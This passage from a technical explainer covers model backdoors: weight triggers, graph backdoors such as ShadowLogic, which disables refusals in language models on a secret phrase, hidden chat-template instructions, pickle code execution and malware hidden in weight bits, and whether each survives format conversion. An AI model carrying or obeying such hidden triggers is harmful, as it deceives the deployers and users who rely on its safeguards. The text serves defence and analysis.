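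Disrupting the activations at the last position, at any layer, removes almost all of this backdoor's effect. But an inspector couldn't cut this bottleneck out of the file, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and no particular set of them corresponds to the bottleneck. Disrupting those activations can also make the model produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues studied one trigger in one model and warn against assuming that other backdoors work the same way.

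A part of the network that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, examined the same models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large collection. One type of autoencoder yielded features that perfectly separated triggered prompts from others. In the best runs, adding such a feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by 79 percentage points. Another type also yielded perfect detectors, but adding these features produced French in only 2% of cases, and removing them cut switching by only 6 points. The outputs of attention heads and MLPs often contained good detectors too, but changing them rarely changed the language.

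Some backdoors appear to have no dedicated neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, attacked with poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. The experimenters removed the neurons least active on clean data until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. In several cases the attack success rate did not change. The largest falls in the other cases, 25 and 28 points, varied so much between runs that they may be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that the network learns the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use, as in the second version of the three-pixel network. The experiment supports this, but it can rule out only dedicated neurons that stay quiet on clean data.

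How far a backdoor spreads through a network may depend on the training history. Yu and colleagues planted their compact backdoors by briefly fine-tuning finished models on 1,000 examples, whereas Gaperon learned its backdoor while it was learning French. No study cited here varies only the training history, so its effect is uncertain.

### Why the numbers do not give it away

In all the successful searches described above, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare triggered inputs with clean ones and see which parts of the network reacted. A recipient who has only the file sees a long list of weights, and their function is hard to work out for several reasons.

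Many different files can contain the same backdoor. In the three-pixel network, the weight of 6 out of h3 might look suspicious because it is the largest, so an attacker could halve it to 3 and double the weights into h3, to 2.6 and −0.6. The network would still compute exactly the same function, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Reordering the hidden neurons, together with their weights, would not change the function either.

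The function of a weight also depends on the data. The neuron h3 is a trigger detector only because the third pixel is dark in every clean image. If some clean images had a bright third pixel and B was their correct label, the same neuron with the same weights would help classify them correctly. The weights alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

In a large network, the changes to individual weights can also be very small. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen change in the network's output. For a single input it is

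ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖²

where z is the list of numbers entering the layer, d is the change needed in the numbers leaving it (before the non-linear function), and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The total size of ΔW, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖d‖/‖z‖. Suppose that this is 1 and that the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Spread over a million weights, the change averages about 0.001 per weight, while ordinary weights in such a layer might be around 0.03. No single number would stand out.

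The change has a simple structure, since every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same list z. More generally, its rank, the number of independent patterns from which its rows are built, is at most the number of inputs whose output changes. The rank can be much lower if those inputs produce similar values at the layer's input, as inputs with the same trigger might. But the file contains only the sum W + ΔW, so the recipient cannot see this structure directly without a clean copy of W to subtract.

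Evans and Tanner also prove that the change cannot be arbitrarily small. To alter the answer to a correctly classified input, its size must be at least

margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is the gap between the two highest logits and L is a bound on how quickly the logits can change as the weights change. An input that the network classifies with a large margin therefore needs a larger change. These formulas give the least that an attacker must do, and an actual backdoor, which has to work on many inputs, may change the weights much more.

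Statistics computed over many weights can sometimes reveal a backdoor even when no individual weight looks odd. Karayalçin and colleagues propose a data-free test of this kind for vision transformers. It is intended for subtle triggers spread across the whole image, such as a slight warping, not small patches like those in the original BadNets.

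## What does a model file contain, and where in it can an attack hide?

The backdoors described so far are all in the weight values. Most model files also hold other things, and an attacker can tamper with those too.

A model file can have four kinds of content. Tensors are arrays of numbers that hold the weights. In the backdoored three-pixel network, the three weights leading to logit B form a tensor containing 0, 2 and 6. A computation graph stores the architecture as data, listing the operations, such as "multiply these two tensors" or "apply ReLU", and the connections between them. Executable code is a program, or an instruction to run one. Metadata is everything else, such as the model's name, licence and settings. For a language model, it may include the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens and back, and a chat template, which sets out how to combine a user's message with other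 text before the model receives it.

### What each format stores

PyTorch and TensorFlow are software libraries for building neural networks, and Keras is a simpler interface to such libraries. PyTorch's traditional file format is based on pickle, Keras's on HDF5 and TensorFlow's on SavedModel. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, developed safetensors to replace pickle. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format for moving models between libraries. GGUF is a format for storing language models for use on ordinary computers. The llama.cpp project introduced it in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. TensorRT is Nvidia's software for running models quickly on its own chips, which compiles each model into a file called an engine.

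| Format | Tensors | Computation graph | Executable code | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with pickle | Yes | Usually no | Can call Python functions during loading | Almost any Python data |
| safetensors | Yes | No | No | Text entries |
| Keras HDF5 | Yes | A description of the layers | Python code in some custom layers | Training settings |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | Yes | No Python code, but some graph operations can read or write files | Descriptions of inputs and outputs, extra files such as word lists |
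| ONNX | Yes, in the file or next to it | Yes | No, though the graph can require custom operations installed separately | Text entries |
| GGUF | Yes, often quantized | No | No, except for the template's own small language | Settings, tokenizer, chat template, stated origin |
| TensorRT engine | Yes, rearranged for the chip | Yes, in compiled form | Yes, compiled for the chip | Names and shapes of inputs and outputs |

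The PyTorch row includes the word "usually" because developers can save a model in two ways. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) recommends saving only the "state dict", a list of named tensors. A developer can also save the whole model as a Python object, but the file then records the model's classes only by name, so whoever loads it needs the code that defines them.

If a file format doesn't store the computation graph, the loading program must supply the architecture. A GGUF file, for example, names the architecture, such as "llama", and the program must have its own implementation of it. The GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, lists a stored computation graph only as a possible future extension.

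An ONNX file can hold operations in several places. According to ONNX's *Introduction to the IR*, a model has a main graph and its own local functions, and an operation in the graph can contain another graph. ONNX's *IR.md* explains that a function is itself a small graph that the software can substitute wherever the function's name appears. An inspection therefore has to cover the functions and nested graphs as well as the main graph. The weights may be in separate files, so checking only the main file could miss them.

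The table describes single files, but developers often publish a model as a folder. A folder might contain weights in safetensors, settings and a tokenizer in text files, and Python code for an unusual architecture. Any protection from safetensors then applies only to the weights file.

### The same tensor in two formats

The tensor containing 0, 2 and 6 is small enough to write out in full. If each number takes 32 bits, or four bytes, the data take up twelve bytes. The tables below give bytes in hexadecimal notation, which writes each byte as two digits, from 00 to FF. Both formats put the least significant byte of a number first.

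Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies three parts: an eight-byte number giving the length of the header, the header itself, and the raw data. With the tensor named "B.weight", a complete file could look like this:

| Position | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–71 | `{"B.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}` and two spaces | Name, number type, shape and position of the tensor |
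| 72–83 | `00 00 00 00` `00 00 00 40` `00 00 C0 40` | 0, 2 and 6 |

The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data. "F32" means 32-bit numbers, and the shape [3] means one row of three. The offsets 0 and 12 count from the start of the data, so the program reads the first twelve bytes after the header. The two spaces are optional padding.

Changing the 6 to 0 would disable the backdoor and alter only the last two bytes of this file, from `C0 40` to `00 00`. Both versions are valid safetensors files with identical headers.

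GGUF needs more bytes for the same tensor, because its header has more fields and it requires at least an architecture name. With the invented name "toy", a file in version 3 of the format would have this layout:

| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The letters GGUF |
| 4–7 | Format version: 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors: 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries: 1 |
| 24–66 | The metadata entry: `general.architecture` is "toy" |
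| 67–106 | Tensor name "B.weight", one dimension of length 3, number type 0 (32-bit), data offset 0 |
| 107–127 | 21 zero bytes, so that the data start at a multiple of 32 |
| 128–139 | `00 00 00 00` `00 00 00 40` `00 00 C0 40` |

The last twelve bytes are the same as in the safetensors file, so a converter can copy them unchanged. GGUF can also store a tensor in one of many quantized types, and the bytes would then differ. No existing program could run this example, since none implements an architecture called "toy".

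### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. It is popular because developers can store complicated objects without writing their own code for it, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the objects, such as "make a list" or "create an object of this class", which the loading program carries out in order.

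Some of these instructions refer to functions. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module, a file stores a function by name, without its code. The loading program finds the function in the Python software on the user's computer, importing the relevant module if necessary, and instructions in the file can then make the program call it. Python includes functions that delete files and start other programs, and the ordinary pickle loader doesn't restrict which ones a file may use. An attacker can therefore run commands on the user's computer without putting a conventional program in the file. The documentation tells users never to unpickle data from an untrusted source.

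A PyTorch file stores its pickle instructions separately from the weights. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved models as uncompressed ZIP archives. In each archive, `data.pkl` contains the instructions, the `data` folder contains the weights, and two other files record the format version and the byte order. An attacker can add a malicious instruction to `data.pkl` without changing any weights. The instruction runs while the user loads the model, so it needs no trigger. Removing the instruction would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

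PyTorch normally adds a checksum for each file in the archive, which helps detect accidental damage. The checksums do not stop an attacker, who can compute new ones after changing the files.

### How PyTorch loads files now

PyTorch opens these files with `torch.load`, which has a setting called `weights_only`. When it is on, the loader can import only the functions and classes needed for tensors and some basic data types. The setting was off by default until version 2.6. PyTorch's developers announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, after warning users since version 2.4. As an example of the danger, they cited an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company.

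The current default doesn't apply if a program supplies its own version of the pickle module, and a program can still turn it off. PyTorch recommends turning it off for old files that contain a whole model object. When the restricted loader rejects a file, the error message includes instructions for loading it anyway and a warning to do so only if the user trusts the source. A user in a hurry may follow the instructions without checking the source.

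Researchers have also found ways around the restriction. Corgea's *PyTorch*, a security company's copy of a public advisory, describes CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a file run code even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, published in January, that let a specially made checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory during restricted loading and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.

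The restricted loader is still much safer than the old default. *SECURITY.md*, the security policy for PyTorch 2.6, called it secure "to our knowledge" but said that it exposed much more to attack than safetensors does. The current *torch.load* documentation warns users never to load data from an untrusted source, even though `weights_only` is now on by default.

### What safetensors removed

A safetensors file has no place for instructions to the loading program. Its header may contain only tensor descriptions and optional text entries, and the rest of the file is numbers. Hugging Face defines "safe" to mean that a user can open a file downloaded at random without expecting it to run arbitrary code.

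The format also has rules against other kinds of abuse. The software limits the header to 100 megabytes, since an enormous header could overwhelm the program reading it. Tensors must not share bytes, so loading them should not use more memory than the file's size. The data must also have no gaps, which prevents someone from making one file that is valid in two formats.

PyTorch's own format is less strict about unused data. If a developer saves five numbers from an array of 999, the file contains all 999. PyTorch's documentation describes this as a file-size issue, but it also means that an ordinary PyTorch file can contain numbers the model doesn't use.

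Safetensors does not check the values of the weights. A file may even contain infinity or "not a number", the special value for an undefined result. Checking for such values would not catch the backdoor in the three-pixel network, since 6 is an ordinary weight. The format's safety claim covers only opening the file, and a weight backdoor acts later, when the network runs.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

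Unlike the original BadNets attacker, someone who supplies a file with its own computation graph can add a separate trigger detector. In the three-pixel network, they could leave all 20 weights of the honest version unchanged and add one operation to the calculation of B:

B = 2 h2 + 10 · [p3 > 0.5]

The expression in square brackets is 1 if the third pixel is brighter than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. On clean images it is 0, so the network gives the same answers as before. On a triggered image it adds 10 to B, so the answer is always B.

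This is a graph backdoor. Some researchers call it an "architectural backdoor", especially when a user might take over the architecture and train it afresh. Suppose a user distrusts the 20 weights, replaces them with random numbers and retrains the network on clean images. The third pixel is dark in all of these images, so the extra operation always gives 0 and training does not adjust the weights to compensate for it. After training, the operation still adds 10 to B on a triggered image, and the backdoor works unless the new weights give A a lead of more than 10. The same retraining would remove a weight backdoor, because it replaces the weights that contain the backdoor. To remove a graph backdoor, the user has to rebuild the architecture from a trusted description.

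In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied this idea to language models. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models and so has a commercial interest in the threat. They altered the ONNX graphs of two small models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The added operations check whether a prompt contains a secret phrase. If it does, they shift the model's activations along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests, and the model then often complies with such requests.

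On a standard collection of harmful requests, the success rate was 0% for both original models, 62% for the altered Phi-3 and 70% for the altered Llama. The altered models took about 1.2% longer to respond, or roughly 5 milliseconds, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

These results show that the graph can turn off refusals, but they are weaker evidence that the change stays hidden. Schulz and colleagues compare the altered models with the originals but do not report the altered models' success rate without the secret phrase. They describe the altered models' ordinary answers as visually indistinguishable from the originals'. A score on a standard test would be stronger evidence that the models' normal abilities had not changed.

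Anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can remove its refusals without a backdoor, so an attacker needs one only when someone else runs the model. A plausible victim is a company that downloads the altered file and offers the model to customers, believing that it refuses harmful requests. Anyone who knows the trigger phrase could then get around the refusals.

Schulz and colleagues cite two other graph backdoors with different effects. One made Phi-3 mini output a fixed phrase in response to a trigger, and the other, by Ring and Divyanshu, made a network that identifies people fail to recognise a particular person. Ring and Divyanshu also found that a graph backdoor can survive fine-tuning or pruning. Schulz and colleagues think the same would be true for their language models but did not test it. HiddenLayer has reported that a graph backdoor still worked after conversion from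 ONNX to TensorRT, although the experiments in the *ShadowLogic* paper were on ONNX models.

A graph backdoor is easier to find than a weight backdoor if the recipient has a trusted copy of the graph, because comparing the two graphs would show the operations and constants that the attack added. Schulz and colleagues disguised the trigger check as ordinary matrix arithmetic, which might mislead someone who has only the altered graph. They say that traditional model checksums are ineffective against the attack. This is true of a checksum calculated from the weights alone, but a checksum of the whole ONNX file would change.

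### Instructions in a chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which the program running the model builds using a chat template. The template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and may add general instructions from the developer. In GGUF, the template is a metadata entry written in Jinja, a small language for generating text.

An attacker could add an instruction to the template, such as one to recommend a certain website whenever someone asks for software. The model would receive this instruction together with the user's message, but the user would normally see only the message they typed. Jinja has conditions, so the template could include the instruction only if the conversation contains a particular word. That word would then be a trigger, and the model would have a backdoor even though its weights and architecture had not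 changed.

The attack works better on a model that follows instructions closely. Such a model may follow the attacker's instructions as reliably as its developer's, because both arrive in the same way. The malicious template has no effect if the program running the model uses a template from a different source.

A malicious template is text that a person can read, unlike a backdoor in the weights. Most templates are short enough to check by eye or to compare with the one the original developer published. A check of the weights would miss the attack, because the weights behave normally with a harmless template.

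A template can also deliver ordinary malware. Jinja templates can contain program-like expressions, and a program that evaluates them without restrictions may let a malicious template run code on the computer. GGUF cannot prevent this because it only stores the template as text, so users have to rely on the program that processes it.

An attacker could also target the tokenizer. GGUF stores it partly as a numbered list of tokens, and the model works only with the numbers. If an attacker swapped the entries for "yes" and "no", the program would print "no" when the model output the original number for "yes". The swap would take effect without a trigger, so ordinary testing would probably expose it.

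GGUF files can also record who made a model, which model it came from and who quantized it. ggml describes the entries about a model's source as useful for tracking provenance. They help if the person who wrote the file was honest, but an attacker can fill them in too, and the format has no way to verify them. A digital signature can link a file to whoever signed it.

### Malware in the low-order bits of weights

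An attacker can also use weights as storage space. A 32-bit weight is more precise than most networks need, so an attacker can change its least significant bits with almost no effect on the output. The weight of 1.3 in the three-pixel network has the bytes `66 66 A6 3F`, and the first of these is the least significant. Whatever value that byte takes, the weight stays between about 1.29999 and 1.30002.

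An attacker could replace such bytes with pieces of a malicious program. At one byte per weight, the 281,000 weights of the original BadNets digit network could hold about 281 kilobytes. A language model with eight billion 32-bit weights could hold eight gigabytes, far more than most malware needs. Many language models use 16-bit weights, which leave less room. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit type, changing only the lowest bit can alter a weight by almost 0.8%.

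The hidden program is not intended to affect the model's answers, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. The computer treats the program's bytes as parts of numbers and multiplies those numbers like any others. A malware scanner that searches for known sequences of bytes may miss the program, since its pieces are spread over many weights. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would usually destroy it.

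The hidden program can do harm only if a second program collects the pieces and runs them. The second program could be malware already on the computer, or code that the pickle part of the same PyTorch file runs during loading. A safetensors file can also contain the hidden bytes, but the attacker would have to get the second program onto the computer another way.

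## Why does a weight backdoor survive conversion to another file format?

Converting a PyTorch file to safetensors gets rid of any malicious pickle instructions but not of a weight backdoor, for a reason that fits into a short argument:

1. A network's output depends only on its architecture, its weights and its input.
2. An exact conversion changes neither the architecture nor the weights.
3. The converted network therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, including every triggered input.

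If a converter writes the same weights w in a different arrangement of bytes, and the program loading the new file carries out the same operations, then the network's output f(x; w) is unchanged for every input x. A backdoor therefore survives conversion for the same reason that the network can still recognise stop signs.

Suppose a converter removed the backdoor from the three-pixel network. The new network would output A for the triggered input (0.9, 0.2, 1), where the original outputs B. The two networks would compute different functions, so the converter must have changed a weight or an operation, although nothing in the file indicates which one to change.

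Some converters delete operations that have no effect. They can safely delete h3 from the clean network, where it always outputs zero. Deleting h3 from the backdoored network would be safe only if the third pixel were always dark, which a converter cannot determine from the weights.

Many language models sample each token from the probabilities that softmax computes from the logits, so their text varies from one run to the next. An exact conversion preserves the logits, so the attacker's output is as probable after the conversion as before it.

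### What a converter does

A typical converter first reads the tensors exactly as the old file stores them. The weight of 1.3 in the three-pixel network has no exact binary form, so a 32-bit file stores it as about 1.29999995. That rounding happened when somebody first stored the weight, and the converter copies the stored value.

The converter then renames the tensors, because libraries use different names for the same layer. The network's arithmetic does not use these names, so this step is also exact. A mistake in the list of names could attach a tensor to the wrong layer, but the network would then usually fail on clean inputs too.

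The order of the numbers may also have to change. The weights from the three hidden neurons to the two logits form a small table:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 6 |

One library might store this table row by row, as 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, and another column by column, as 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 6. Changing from one order to the other is called transposing. It preserves every weight and connection as long as the new program expects the new order, so the 6 still connects h3 to B.

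Some converters also fuse layers, which means combining two steps of the calculation into one. A common case is normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales the numbers from the layer before it. Suppose the original file computed the input to h3 by subtracting 0.2 from p3, multiplying by 1.3 and subtracting 0.04. A converter can multiply this out:

1.3 (p3 − 0.2) − 0.04 = 1.3 p3 − 0.3

The two sides are equal in algebra but only nearly equal on a computer, which rounds after each operation. Fusing also changes the numbers in the file, so it isn't strictly an exact conversion, although the function is almost the same. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a description of Apple's AI chip and its software, the optimiser accepts a fused version of attention only if its output matches the original's within a tolerance.

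Finally, the converter writes the weights to the new file. Their values stay exactly the same if the new file uses the same number type or a wider one, such as 32-bit numbers for weights previously stored in 16 bits. If the type is narrower, the converter has to round.

Two programs with identical weights can give slightly different outputs because they add numbers in a different order. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) measured such differences in networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. Repeated runs gave identical results. Changing the number of processor threads from one to six moved even the most affected group of outputs by no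 more than 0.00000022 on average.

### How large an error the backdoor can survive

These small errors matter only if they change the network's answer. Let e be the largest amount by which a conversion moves any logit. In the worst case, the highest logit falls by e and the second highest rises by e, so the margin between them shrinks by 2e. The predicted class therefore cannot change if

margin > 2e

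This holds for both clean and triggered inputs. With a smaller margin, the bound no longer rules out a change of class, but the class may still stay the same.

The BadNet gave "speed limit" a probability of 95% for the stop sign with the Post-it note, so no other class can have had more than 5%. Softmax makes each probability proportional to exp(logit), so the margin between the "speed limit" logit and any other was at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. To change the label, a conversion would have to move some logit by more than half that margin, or about 1.47.

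Rounding the three-pixel network to 16 bits moves its logits far less than that. There are two common 16-bit types. The ordinary 16-bit float keeps about three significant decimal digits, and bfloat16 keeps between two and three but covers a much wider range of sizes. For the triggered input (0.9, 0.2, 1), storing the weights in each type gives these results:

| Number type | 1.3 becomes | 0.3 becomes | h3 | B | A |
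|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit float | 1.29980 | 0.30005 | 0.99976 | 5.9985 | 1.4 |
| bfloat16 | 1.296875 | 0.30078 | 0.99609 | 5.9766 | 1.4 |

Both types represent all the other weights (0, 1, −1, 2 and 6) exactly. The margin before rounding is 4.6, so the answer stays the same if every logit moves by less than 2.3. Even rounding to bfloat16 moves logit B by only 0.023, about a hundredth of that. On clean inputs h3 stays at zero, so rounding does not change the logits.

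Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight in a large network, and the errors partly add up and partly cancel as they pass through many layers. The only practical way to find e is therefore to run both versions on the same inputs. The bound still shows that answers with a narrow margin are most at risk.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, found this pattern in clean models after 8-bit conversion, which rounds much more coarsely. Among the conversions that kept the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, random pairs of one input whose label had changed and one whose label had not showed the first with the smaller original margin 90% to 97% of the time. The pattern did not hold for two networks designed for phones, where 8-bit conversion ruined accuracy.

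A well-trained BadNet should have wide margins on most triggered inputs, because its training lowers the loss on triggered examples as well as clean ones. The margins can be narrower on triggers that differ from those in training, such as a sticker in poor light. Those are the inputs on which rounding could make a successful attack fail or a failed one succeed.

### How closely real conversions match the original

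The 32-bit conversions that researchers have measured mostly match the original model very closely. Rane converted four image classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of text, using four common packages (ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT). All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the PyTorch original on all 7,854 images or all 1,938 sentences.

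*An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared networks' outputs before and after conversion. It covered five architectures, trained in both Keras and PyTorch, with ten copies of each, and converted them to ONNX and to CoreML, Apple's format. The average error after conversion to ONNX was between 0.000000007 and 0.000002, and no test input changed its label. The largest of these averages is several hundred thousand times smaller than the 1.47 needed to change the label of the stop sign. The comparison is rough, because these are average errors in other networks, but an error in one logit would have to be far larger than these averages to disable that backdoor.

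CoreML did worse. The average error reached 0.16 in one case, and up to 0.7% of the labels changed. The study suggested that changes to the network's structure or numerical defects in Apple's software might have caused this, but did not trace the problem. *ML-EXray* (2021) also found that a 32-bit model could lose 1% to 2% of its accuracy when running on a phone, because the phone's arithmetic differed slightly.

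Converters also contain bugs. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined about 200 failures in two converters that produce ONNX files. The software crashed in 56% of cases and produced a wrong model in 33%. Most failures arose while the converter was translating individual operations.

Software that optimises the computation graph can introduce errors too. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) found 56 previously unknown bugs in ONNX Runtime and TVM, another program that prepares models for particular chips. Developers confirmed 42, of which 33 were in optimisation steps. Schulz and colleagues cite Louloudakis and Rajan's tests of ONNX's own optimiser, in which about 9% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. These researchers were all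 looking for failures, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary conversion goes wrong.

A conversion bug that changes the function the network computes could disable a backdoor by accident. But there is no reason to expect it to affect only triggered inputs, and a bug large enough to change a confident prediction would probably reduce accuracy on clean inputs too. The user would then look for a better conversion, and a correct one would preserve the backdoor.

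Still, a converted model that matches the original on clean inputs may differ from it on other inputs. The 2022 study also tested adversarial examples, made by nudging each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Converting the Keras version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, to CoreML changed no labels on ordinary test images. On the adversarial images, it changed 92% of the labels, and the attack's success rate rose from 46% to 90%. Conversion to ONNX changed none of these labels.

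Triggered inputs are also unlike the images in an ordinary test set, so an inexact conversion might change how the network classifies them without affecting clean accuracy. But unlike adversarial examples, they contain a trigger that the network has trained on and usually classifies with confidence. The poor conversion in the LeNet-5 result made the attack more successful, so the result is a reason to test triggered inputs separately and doesn't support the idea that a poor conversion makes a model safer.

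### When the trigger changes on the way to the network

In the argument above, "input" means the numbers that reach the first layer after other software has processed the user's photograph or text. A user who changes the file format often changes that software too. If the new software changes the form in which the trigger reaches the network, the backdoor may not activate even though every weight is the same.

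For example, suppose the three-pixel network is part of a program that shrinks a larger photograph by keeping one pixel out of every four. An attacker brightens the pixel that becomes p3, so p3 is 1 and the network answers B. After a conversion, a new program shrinks the photograph by averaging each group of four pixels. The attacker's group contains one bright pixel and three dark ones, so p3 is 0.25, h3 is 0.025 and the trigger adds only 0.15 to B. For a photograph with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.2, A is still 1.4, and the network gives the correct answer. If the attacker brightens all four pixels in the group, p3 is 1 again and the backdoor works with either program.

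Colour can change in a similar way. Caffe, an early library for image networks, usually expects each pixel's colours in the order blue, green, red, while many other programs supply red, green, blue. If the order is wrong, a yellow square reaches the network as light blue. The clean images have the wrong colours too, so accuracy is likely to fall. A user who notices and corrects the order also restores the trigger.

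A mismatch may be harder to notice with text. Two versions of a tokenizer might split all common words the same way but a rare string differently. If the trigger is a rare string, as many triggers are, the model would receive different tokens for it but the same tokens for ordinary prompts. A different chat template can also change the text around the trigger.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, edited the weights of language models so that a chosen token would lead to a fixed output. Even when a program bypasses the tokenizer and inserts the token's number, the output depends on the surrounding text, the settings for choosing output tokens and the program that runs the model.

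Tanveer also tried some of the edited models as GGUF files and found that the triggers did not always behave as before. The tokenization, template and program changed along with the file format, so these demonstrations cannot show which change made the difference. Tanveer's backdoor scanner gave its strongest verdict to four of five backdoored models. The exception was a version prepared for Ollama, a program that runs GGUF models, but Tanveer does not consider the change of program a proven cause.

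The names of the GGUF files did not reliably describe their contents. Tanveer inspected four of them, including one whose name referred to INT8, an 8-bit number type. Each file contained 197 tensors in bfloat16 and 58 in 32-bit floats, and none in 8 bits. For the INT8 version, Tanveer had rounded the weights to 8-bit steps and then converted them back to floating-point numbers, so the experiment tested the effect of rounding, not of an 8-bit GGUF file. The tensor types listed in a GGUF file's header show how it stores its weights.

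### Direct measurements are scarce

People were already moving models between frameworks when the BadNets attack appeared. In 2017 the most popular collection of trained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, which hosted 39 models. Gu and colleagues pointed out that scripts could convert Caffe models for use in TensorFlow, Keras, Theano, CoreML, MXNet and neon. They concluded that a malicious model in the collection could eventually reach many users of those frameworks. They did not test whether a BadNet's trigger still worked after conversion.

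The obvious way to test whether a weight backdoor survives conversion is to compare its attack success rate on the same triggered inputs before and after. None of the studies cited here reports this comparison for an ordinary change of format.

Wei, Fan and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). They collected 38,387 Android apps and extracted 89 models, most of them in TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones. To test DeepPayload, an existing graph backdoor, they had to convert such models to ordinary TensorFlow, add the backdoor and convert them back. They report that the conversion affected neither normal performance nor the attack success rate, but they give no table of results before and after.

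Wei and colleagues also planted weight backdoors. Phone formats are not suitable for training, so they rebuilt the models in Keras, copied every layer and weight, and checked that both versions gave identical results on the same inputs. They then retrained these copies on poisoned images. With a white square as the trigger, as in BadNets, the attack success rate averaged 95.3% over 11 models from real apps. Clean accuracy averaged 90.8%, compared with 91.2% for the original models. The attack plan includes converting the retrained models back to the phone format, but the paper does not report separate success rates for the two formats.

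*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) applies the same equivalence argument but does not test it on backdoors. It rebuilds phone models in PyTorch with the same structure and weights, so any attack that works on the PyTorch version should also work on the phone version.

In *Persistent Backdoors*, from the security company HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested directly whether a graph backdoor survives conversion. They took a network that detects whether a person is in the picture and added operations that look for a red square in the top left corner and, if it is there, force the answer "no person". The backdoor worked on every triggered test image in PyTorch and gave the same results after conversion to ONNX. It also survived further conversion to TensorRT. The article describes a weight backdoor in the same network too, but the researchers tested it only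 against further training, not conversion.

The case that weight backdoors survive conversion therefore rests mainly on the equivalence argument and on measurements of clean models, with the remark by Wei and colleagues as informal support. It is still strong, because a 32-bit conversion that reproduces the original logits to within a few millionths changes them too little to remove a confident backdoor.

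### What each conversion does to each attack

The equivalence argument applies only to what the conversion preserves. An attack hidden outside the weights may disappear if the converter leaves out the part of the model's files that contains it.

Pickle code is the clearest example of what conversion removes, since none of the usual target formats stores it. But the code can run when the converter loads the old file, so it may infect the computer even though the new file doesn't contain it. Anyone converting an untrusted PyTorch file should therefore use the restricted loader, preferably on an isolated machine.

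Whether a graph backdoor survives conversion depends on where the new program gets its architecture. PyTorch's older ONNX exporter runs the model once on a sample input and records the operations. Ring and Divyanshu wrote their trigger check as tensor operations, which such an exporter records like any others. If they had written it as a Python "if" statement, the exporter would have recorded only the branch that the sample followed. With a clean sample, the backdoor would have been missing from the ONNX file.

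The table covers a correct conversion of a folder that contains a 32-bit PyTorch checkpoint, Python code for the architecture and a chat template.

| Where the attack hides | To safetensors, still 32-bit | To ONNX, still 32-bit | To GGUF, with 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight values (a weight backdoor) | Survives, because the converter copies every value | Survives, because copying or fusing the weights leaves the function almost unchanged | Very likely survives, because 16-bit rounding usually moves the logits much less than the margin |
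| Pickle code | Disappears from the new file, because the format has no place for it, but may run during conversion | Disappears from the new file, because the exporter writes only operations, tensors and metadata, but may run during conversion | Disappears from the new file, because GGUF stores no pickle instructions, but may run during conversion |
| Extra operations (a graph backdoor) | Not in the new file, which has no graph, but returns if the user runs the altered Python code with it | Survives if the exporter records the extra operations | Disappears if the program that runs the file uses its own clean version of the architecture |
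| Chat template | Not in the weights file, but survives if the user copies the rest of the folder | Usually not in the ONNX file, but survives if the user copies the rest of the folder | Survives if the converter copies the template into the metadata |
| Low-order bits (hidden malware) | Survives, because every bit of every weight stays the same | Survives in weights that the exporter copies, but not in those it recalculates by fusing layers | Usually destroyed, because rounding discards the low-order bits |

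## Does quantization remove the backdoor?

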